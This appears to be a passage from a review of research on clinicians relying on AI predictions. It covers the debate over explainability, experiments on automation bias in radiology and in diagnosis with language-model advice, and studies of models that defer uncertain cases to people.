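Some philosophers and doctors think that experiments on explanations matter less than they seem to, because a professional may reasonably rely on a tool that nobody can explain. In a 2019 passage that Theunissen and Browning quote, the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary and that opaque models are not radically different from much of routine medicine. He thinks that careful testing of whether an intervention works matters most, and that putting explanation ahead of testing wastes resources, delays progress and harms patients.

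Theunissen and Browning reply that a good test result may not carry over to actual use. They describe a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit images. In practice, many images were blurred or off-centre, and the system often could not read them, which made it a burden to the nurses. An explanation of each prediction would not have fixed that. They want hospitals to have an "institutional explanation", an account of how the developers trained and tested the model, which patients it suits and who checks it over time. A doctor who knows that a skin-cancer model was trained mainly on images of light skin can be wary of its predictions for patients with darker skin, even without knowing how it reached them.

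Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Critical Engagement* that it is valuable to understand individual recommendations. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a model recommends another. She sees that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. Deferring to an opaque model would have led her to the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing to use on her next patient. If the link to ethnicity had been a mistake, she could have spotted it and kept to her own plan.

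They accept that hospitals can test an opaque model's accuracy and fairness without understanding how it works. They conclude that transparency gives a hospital a reason to prefer one model over another, but that greater accuracy could outweigh it.

The disagreement depends partly on the human's role. A track record shows how often a model is right, but not which of its predictions are wrong. To improve on the model, a radiologist needs either some insight into how it reached a prediction or evidence of her own. London's argument therefore supports letting a well-tested model decide some cases alone more than it supports having a person approve every prediction. If the model defers the other cases to people, the hospital needs a track record for the model on the cases it decides and a separate one for the people who decide the rest.

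Evidence for London's position would come from tests that measure patients' outcomes in the hospitals that use a model, repeated as patients and equipment change. If such tests regularly missed errors that doctors caught by looking at the model's reasons, that would be evidence against his position.

To test Lim and colleagues' claim, researchers could randomly give doctors the same model with or without explanations and count how many wrong and right predictions each group rejected. A later test without the model would show whether the doctors had learned anything. The laboratory results so far give the claim limited support. Explanations helped in large mazes, where the path was an exact account of the AI's answer, but mostly increased agreement with the AI on beer reviews and LSAT questions. Lim and colleagues could answer that an explanation counts as transparent only if it closely matches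 how the model works, which after-the-fact highlights may not do. They leave open whether the most accurate models can be explained that closely.

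## Experiments with clinicians who receive a prediction on every case

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had no special training for the task. Clinicians have seen many similar patients and often know a patient's medical history, which the model may not use, so they should be better at noticing a wrong prediction. Researchers have tested this by showing clinicians a prediction on every case. Some predictions came from a real model, and the researchers made others wrong on purpose.

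### Radiologists and a predicted probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each condition, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

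Radiologists read X-rays with the patient's clinical history, with probabilities from CheXpert, with both, or with neither. CheXpert is a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it does not use clinical history. Most radiologists read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the AI's predictions. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it.

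Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every patient. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the specialists, so an error that all five made would count as a right answer.

By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from patients without it. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided judgment with the AI's probability would have been better than 86% of them. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not clearly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to those probabilities. They also took about 4% longer per patient. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing their average error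 by 4%, but this gain is small because the average error was only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The average combines effects in opposite directions. The AI's predictions helped when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and when the radiologist would have been unsure without them. They did harm when the predicted probability was in the middle range, or when the radiologist would have been confident that the condition was absent. For example, a radiologist who is rightly confident that a lung is clear might start to doubt her reading after seeing a predicted probability of 45%.

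### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

Extra information cannot make an ideal decision-maker less accurate on average, so the harm on these cases implies that the radiologists made some mistake. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

odds with the AI = (odds without the AI)<sup>*d*</sup> × (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)<sup>*b*</sup>.

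An ideal radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting version, *d* is 0.88 but *b* is only 0.26, so evidence from the AI that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

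Distrust does not seem to be the reason. Before the experiment, the radiologists learned how the AI's accuracy compared with that of other radiologists and saw 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, either. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts her assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever she changes her decision, she changes it to the one an ideal radiologist would make. Agarwal and colleagues therefore infer a second mistake, a general form of correlation neglect, in which radiologists overlook that the AI's output and their own reading come from the same X-ray.

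The second mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch and estimates a 50% probability, and then the AI predicts 40%. That is high compared with the average patient, so if she treats the AI as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, to 56% with the weights above. But X-rays that look suspicious to her usually get high scores from the AI too, so 40% may be low for such an image. If, among patients with a patch like this, scores near 40% are twice as common in those without the condition as in those with it, the right probability is 33%. If she had accounted for the overlap but still given the AI too little weight, she would have lowered her estimate to 46%.

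Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the cases by how neglecting the overlap should affect a radiologist. The AI's output reduced the average error by 0.095 in cases where this neglect should still move her in the right direction without overshooting, and increased it by 0.042 in cases where it should move her in the wrong direction. The fitted formula predicts the correct directions but smaller changes, 0.018 and 0.023, so it leaves much of the benefit unexplained. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI worked.

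Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these two mistakes, a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's output, and should rarely have a radiologist decide with the AI's help. This supports deferral. However, they estimated unaided accuracy from radiologists who read an ordinary mix of patients and had no reason to think that a model had passed them the cases. The calculation therefore depends on the fixed-human assumption, as retrospective simulations do.

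### Which radiologists gain from a prediction

About 48% of the radiologists whose individual results Agarwal and colleagues could estimate did better with the AI. A hospital that could identify them in advance could show the predictions only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict who would gain, using data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 conditions. They measured a radiologist's gain as the fall in the average distance between her probabilities and the correct ones. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted it.

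Simple comparisons between radiologists can mislead. A radiologist who happens to get 30 hard X-rays without the AI and 30 easy ones with it will look like a poor reader who gained a lot. A hospital could then conclude that weak readers benefit most, even if the AI helps nobody.

How well radiologists know their own accuracy may be a better guide to how much they gain from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their accuracy gained more, as decision theory predicts.

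Results from breast imaging also suggest that a radiologist's seniority has little effect on the average benefit from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

Experience matters more when the prediction is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

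*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion right → wrong | False-alarm scans rated clear: without AI → with AI |
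|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% → 20% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% → 25% | 60% → 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% → 46% | 63% → 63% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best in both experiments, but on the mammograms even they gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. On the brain scans, false alarms did not change how often the very experienced readers called a scan clear, but each percentage in that column comes from only 30 readings. The nine readers were spread over three levels of experience, so one unusually careful or careless person could change a group's result a lot.

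The two columns also measure different things. The brain-scan experiment compares a false alarm with no advice. The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. For example, if the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

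*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis experiment with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below its level without AI. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect recommendations more often.

These results can be consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that experience did not predict who gains, because a radiologist's overall gain depends on right predictions as well as wrong ones. Suppose a novice sees predictions on 100 images, and they lead her to correct 12 mistakes and abandon 6 right answers. An expert seeing the same predictions might correct 7 mistakes and abandon 1 right answer. Both end up with 6 more right answers, even though the novice is much more prone to overreliance. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss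 this difference, which would matter a great deal if the model started to make more errors.

The radiologists in one experiment gave the AI too little weight, while those in another followed many wrong suggestions. These findings can both hold because the weight of 0.26 is an average over all of a real model's predictions, including many that were right and deserved more weight. A radiologist can use those too little and still accept too many of the wrong ones. The form of the advice may also matter. A probability of 45% leaves room for doubt, whereas the mammogram readers saw a single category from a product that had just been right ten times in a row.

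### Doctors advised by language models

A language model can offer a diagnosis and fluent reasons for it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 and others had only the usual reference sources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The trial was not designed to test what happens when the advice is wrong.

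Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a trial in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult the model.

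Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with the right top diagnosis was 18 points lower in the group with flawed advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only for the three patients they were about, scores for those patients must have dropped by about 28 points.

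All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect them. Both groups also received AI advice, so the trial cannot show how the physicians given flawed advice would have done without any advice. But the result depends less than most on how old the model is, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

Qazi and colleagues did not vary how the advice was written, so their trial does not show whether fluent text makes overreliance worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it reviewed had tested directly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience,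 to work without AI or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. The researchers left the model's errors in the advice.

| Form of advice | First diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Radiologists' diagnosis matched a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
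| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(Where the last column gives a range, the two figures are for wrong diagnoses with correct and with incorrect explanations.)

The effect of long, fluent text varied. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, but those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed them much more often. This is surprising because doctors normally make such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In the group that saw lists, the model's first choice was wrong for seven patients, and the right diagnosis was further down the list for three of them.

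The formats are hard to compare because the model made its errors on different patients in each one, and on only four to seven patients per format. Radiologists might have made some of the same wrong diagnoses without the advice. The advice with step-by-step reasoning was also right more often than the advice in the other formats, which could explain part of the gain. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was right, but the advantage was no longer clear when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

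When doctors see the text may matter more than how long it is. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on research at Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before thinking about the case. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who saw a language model's explanation first. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people follow fewer wrong suggestions when something makes them think first.

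Another way to reduce overreliance is to warn doctors about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training and offered them optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average accuracy rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

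The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also amounts to a second opinion on each case, not just a reminder to be careful. It might work less well on errors that the other language models share. Those models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors that a language model makes on its own.

### How far the results apply to patients

The suggestions in these experiments were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a model it had chosen. They were wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms and on half the cases in the planted-error trials. At the 30% error rate, the mammogram results imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced readers and 71% for very experienced readers. If the suggestions were wrong 5% of the time and the readers reacted to them in the same way, accuracy would be 77% for inexperienced readers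 and 80% for very experienced readers.

Readers might react differently, though, and check less when errors are rare, as the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies. Some participants in these trials may also have become suspicious after noticing one or two planted errors, which would make the experiments underestimate overreliance in practice.

A written case also lacks much of the information a doctor would normally have. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language-model advice used written cases or structured tasks. The study tested an AI that made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to a simulated patient. It also found signs of overreliance.

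No patient's treatment depended on the clinicians' answers in any of these experiments. Clinicians might take more care when treatment is at stake, or they might follow the model to protect themselves from blame. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the radiologists in their experiment tried as hard as usual. These radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the same X-rays, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference to the effect of the AI.

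Experiments are also too short to show how reliance changes over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% when it did not. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year.

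The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right, or that they had stopped checking. Agreement rates cannot distinguish the two. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, which might have left less time for checking, but patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all.

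## Experiments in which the model withholds its prediction

Many of the clinicians in the previous experiments followed wrong predictions. A hospital could try to prevent this by hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong and leaving those cases to the clinician. The expected benefit depends on the fixed-human assumption, which is that the clinician will decide these cases as she would without a model. To test this assumption, researchers need people to judge the same cases with and without knowing that a model deferred them.

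### Four messages about the same pictures

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, ran such an experiment with pictures from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Movement triggers the cameras, but wind and heat also set them off, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A model scored each picture from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal and deferred those with scores in a middle band.

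The model deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 test pictures, so its coverage was about 99%. It was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred. The researchers estimate that a conservation project using this approach would need at most about 3 hours of human work a month instead of 302.

Next, 198 online participants each judged 80 of the deferred pictures. They first read about the AI system and practised on ten pictures with its help, and it labelled nine of the ten correctly. Each participant saw 20 of the 80 pictures with each of four messages. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so different people saw the same picture with different messages.

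| Message | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 56.4% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | about 58.9% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

These pictures were very hard to label. Individual volunteers had labelled the whole collection with about 96% accuracy, but the participants did little better than a coin toss on these. The deferral message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and adding it to a prediction raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Neither message's effect is likely to be due to chance.

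This system defers only 1% of pictures, so a gain of 3.5 points on those pictures would hardly change its overall accuracy. If a hospital's system deferred 40% of its images, the same gain would add 1.4 points.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate because they inferred from it that the picture was difficult. The researchers did not record how long people spent on each picture, so they could not check this.

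Part of the 3.5 points might also come from participants looking less carefully at unmarked pictures, instead of more carefully at marked ones. They knew that the AI system deferred some pictures, but not that it had deferred all 80. After seeing several marked as deferred, they could reasonably assume that the unmarked ones were easy. A separate group that had never heard of the model would have provided a better baseline. Still, the pictures were the same and only the message differed, so the result is evidence against assuming that people ignore being told that the model deferred.

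Half the pictures contained an animal, so the experiment also did not test the effect of an uneven mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues found that people given an uneven mix were less accurate on the more common kind of case. Their exploratory analysis suggests this was because they were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. A hospital could warn its radiologists that the deferred images may be mostly of one kind.

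### Why wrong predictions changed more answers

Seeing the prediction made participants less accurate on pictures that the model had labelled wrongly. Their accuracy on these pictures was 41.9% when they saw only the prediction, compared with an average of 50.6% for the other three messages. Bondi and colleagues reported a loss of 8.7 points compared with no message. On pictures that the model had labelled correctly, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points.

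People and the model tended to get the same pictures wrong, which gave wrong predictions more answers to change. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on about 66% of the pictures that the model got right and about 50% of those it got wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that people found wrong predictions more convincing than right ones.

Suppose a participant judges 100 pictures, and the model is right on 50 of them. By herself, she would get 33 of those 50 right, so correct predictions can fix at most 17 mistakes. She would get 25 of the other 50 right, so wrong predictions can spoil up to 25 right answers. In the experiment, both right and wrong predictions changed roughly one in six of the answers that disagreed with them. At that rate, the predictions would fix about 3 of her mistakes and spoil about 4 of her right answers, even if she were no more gullible when the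 model was wrong.

The choice of pictures made this harm likely. Bondi and colleagues selected the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of those with animals and half of the empty ones. Its predictions therefore carried no information about whether a picture contained an animal. People who are right more than half the time will on average lose accuracy by following such predictions, even if they and the model struggle with different pictures.

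A real deferred set may differ from the selected pictures. The model was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. If people had reacted to right and wrong predictions in the same way on that full set, seeing the predictions would have lowered their accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with the 1.8 points calculated from the same reactions for the selected pictures. If the model had been right on about two-thirds of the deferred pictures, seeing the predictions would have slightly raised people's accuracy.

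The prediction also had more influence when people were unsure, raising their agreement with the model by 11.6 points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high. This is a problem for any system that displays predictions on deferred cases, because people are likely to be unsure about many of those cases.

The deferral message seems to have made people more sceptical of the prediction. When they saw both the message and the prediction, their accuracy on pictures the model had labelled wrongly was close to 50% again. But their overall accuracy was only about 2.5 points higher than with the prediction alone, which implies that they also followed fewer correct predictions.

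Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey, and the deferral message improved accuracy for both. Two people are too few to show how experts in general would respond. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, ways of using AI or levels of expertise.

### Clinicians who know that the model has deferred

A clinician often has several questions about one patient, and a model may answer some of them and defer on the rest. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were physicians, and the others were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who train for less time.

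The clinicians read about real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, then decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

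Each clinician judged nine of 45 patients, the first three without a model. For the other six, a model scored each condition using chest X-rays and data from the patient's records. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw most of the scores, but for some conditions they read "the model defers to you" instead. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that this meant the model might or might not have predicted that the condition was present.

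The researchers selected 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold, rather than building a deferral rule. Only 10% of those 28 were right. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right. The results below are for the 28 selected predictions, each of which concerns one condition in one patient.

| Measure | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
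| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment: false positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis: false positive rate | 28% | 44% | 21% |

(The percentages are estimates from statistical models, so the error rates do not combine exactly into the accuracies.)

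For treatment, a false negative means that clinicians did not give a needed treatment, and a false positive means that they gave an unneeded one. Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points from the no-model baseline. Accuracy was 5 points higher when the predictions were withheld than when they were shown, and the remaining 7-point gap from the baseline could be due to chance.

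The improvement came from fewer unneeded treatments, which fell back to about the level without a model. But clinicians still missed 42% of the needed treatments when the model deferred, about as many as when they saw its wrong predictions. This was significantly more than the 31% they missed without a model. Untreated pneumonia is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so a hospital might care more about this increase than about the partial recovery in accuracy.

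Withholding the predictions looks better across all 135 decisions. On the 107 for which both groups saw a prediction, treatment accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% among clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% among those for whom the model sometimes deferred. Weighting by the number of predictions gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without the model, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with selective prediction. But the 77% depends on a nearly perfect choice of which predictions to withhold.

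### Why clinicians may have missed more

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. The first is that clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, which would make them diagnose it less often whether or not it was present. The diagnoses fit this pattern. Compared with having no model, missed conditions rose from 39% to 46% and false alarms fell from 28% to 21%. The treatments fit it less well, because missed treatments rose without a matching fall in unneeded treatments.

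The clinicians had all chosen the correct meaning of the deferral message before they started, so a simple misunderstanding is less likely. But a person can know what a message means and still be influenced by it. A clinician who usually sees a high score when a patient has a condition may come to treat a missing score as a low one.

The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind more easily. If the screen shows a score for heart failure but none for pneumonia, the clinician may think mainly about heart failure. This might even be reasonable, because good evidence that heart failure caused the breathing problem leaves less need for pneumonia to explain it, although the patient could have both.

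Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing cases in which the model displays low and high scores for the patient's other conditions. If clinicians interpret a withheld prediction as "no disease", they should miss more deferred conditions even when the other scores are low. If a displayed condition distracts them, the increase in missed conditions should be larger when that condition has a high score. Researchers could also replace the deferral message with a reminder to consider the condition independently. The reminder should help under either explanation, so this test would be more useful for designing a screen than for finding the cause.

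Clinicians also found the cases slightly harder when the model deferred. On a four-point scale, their average difficulty rating was 1.17 without a model, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with some predictions withheld. The sense of difficulty may have made the Serengeti participants more careful, but it did not prevent missed treatments in this study.

The two experiments need not conflict. Bondi and colleagues report accuracy but not separate rates of missed animals and false alarms, so a similar shift between types of error could have occurred without showing up in their result. Their participants also answered only one question about each picture, with no other scores on the screen for comparison. A deferral message may have a different effect when it appears beside two predictions about the same patient.

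### Problems with the clinical comparison

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they could study the clinicians' responses without building a good deferral rule. A real rule would not have the diagnoses, so it would withhold many right predictions and display some wrong ones. Seeing the deferred predictions would also hurt clinicians' performance less, because more than 10% of those predictions would normally be right. The advantage of withholding predictions over showing them is therefore probably smaller in practice than in the experiment.

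The clinicians never saw the withheld predictions, so the increase in missed treatments does not depend on how bad those predictions were. It could still depend on which conditions the researchers selected, because conditions about which a model is confidently wrong may look different from borderline ones, and clinicians may respond differently when the model defers on them.

The order of the cases is a more serious problem for this result. Every clinician began with the cases that had no model, so a change over the course of the survey could look like an effect of the model. For example, clinicians who became tired or hurried might have missed more treatments in the later cases whether or not they saw a deferral message. The missed-treatment rates in the two later groups of cases were almost the same, at 41% and 42%. Wrong predictions may have raised the rate in one group and deferral may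 have raised it in the other, but something that affected both groups could also have caused the increase.

There is some evidence against a general decline. On the 107 decisions with mostly right predictions, clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases than in the first three. However, the right predictions could have hidden the effects of tiredness. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two later groups fair, but a fair comparison between early and late cases would require a third group that judged all nine patients without a model.

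The results also depend on whether the outcome is diagnosis or treatment. Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnosis as their primary outcome before the experiment, but the main text of the paper's latest version reports treatment and leaves the figures for diagnosis to an appendix. When the predictions were withheld, diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely, to 62% compared with 63% without a model. Missed diagnoses increased by 7 points, but not significantly in statistical terms. The results for diagnosis support withholding wrong predictions more strongly than those for treatment do, and give weaker evidence that withholding them causes harm.

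Registering the primary outcome in advance prevents researchers from choosing the outcome with the most striking result after seeing the data. Treatment is still worth measuring, since a missed treatment affects a patient more directly than a low score on a rating scale. But the finding about missed treatments needs to be tested in a new experiment with missed treatments as the registered primary outcome. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a 10-point change in diagnostic accuracy rather than a change in one type of error. The results also come from only 28 conditions in 23 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for missed treatments under deferral runs from 31% to 53%.

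### Differences by training and experience

Jabbour and colleagues also compared groups of clinicians. They describe these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for statistical significance, because the groups were too small. The table below covers treatment decisions on the same 28 conditions. Each cell gives the result without a model, then with predictions shown, then with predictions withheld.

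| Clinicians | Accuracy | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 62% → 52% → 54% | 32% → 40% → 43% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66% → 48% → 61% | 31% → 43% → 41% |
| Had used decision support before | 61% → 52% → 61% | 35% → 38% → 37% |
| Had not used it before | 64% → 52% → 55% | 30% → 43% → 43% |

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost more accuracy than physicians when shown wrong predictions, and benefited more when the predictions were withheld. This is consistent with the mammogram and brain-scan experiments, in which less experienced readers followed more wrong suggestions. Deferral was associated with a similar rise in missed treatments in both groups, 10 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 11 for physicians.

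Whether clinicians had used decision support before seemed to matter more. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users may better understand the weaknesses of AI. If so, training could reduce the harm from deferral.

But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be men and physicians, which could explain the difference. The survey asked whether they had used a "clinical decision support tool", which could include simple alerts that do not use AI. The difference was also much smaller for diagnosis, where missed conditions rose by 8 points among clinicians without experience and 5 points among those with it. To find out whether training helps, researchers could randomly assign some clinicians to practise with a system that defers,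 then have all of them judge the test cases.

### Showing two possible answers

When a model withholds its predictions, people also lose the correct ones. A compromise is to show people the model's most likely answers and let them choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They selected the questions on which its confidence was lowest, because a model would be likely to defer those.

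The questions covered reading comprehension, web searches, logic, science and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini alone answered 37.7% of the 122 test questions correctly. Online participants who didn't see its answers were right 28.4% of the time. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and was right 38.3% of the time. A third group worked on parts of the questions, a design called subtask delegation.

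| Participants' help | Accuracy, model right (46 questions) | Accuracy, model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two possible answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right. When the main answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The participants were only about as accurate as the model alone, so a system that answered these questions itself would have done about as well.

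Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance. When the model was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. But they were no less accurate on these questions than people who had no suggestions, so many of the wrong suggestions must have replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. Participants working without the model got fewer than one in five of these questions right, so there were few right answers for wrong suggestions to replace. In the Serengeti experiment, people were right on about half the pictures that the model got wrong, so wrong predictions could reduce their accuracy more.

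The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by directing attention to one part of a long text. This fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues. On tedious questions, some people seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion to save effort. People also got some science and logic questions wrong even though one of the two suggestions was correct. In some of these cases the correct suggestion came second, so they may have paid too much attention to the first.

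Varying the number of answers shown may be a better compromise than always showing two, because the length of the list can indicate how uncertain the model is. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a preregistered trial by Cresswell and colleagues that tested conformal prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers whose length varies from case to case. People were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

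The participants in Xu and colleagues' study were lay people, and even those who received no suggestions could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Experts might have caught more of the model's errors, especially on the science questions. The study did not test the effect of a deferral message alone, so it does not show how people would have answered if they had known only that the model was unsure.

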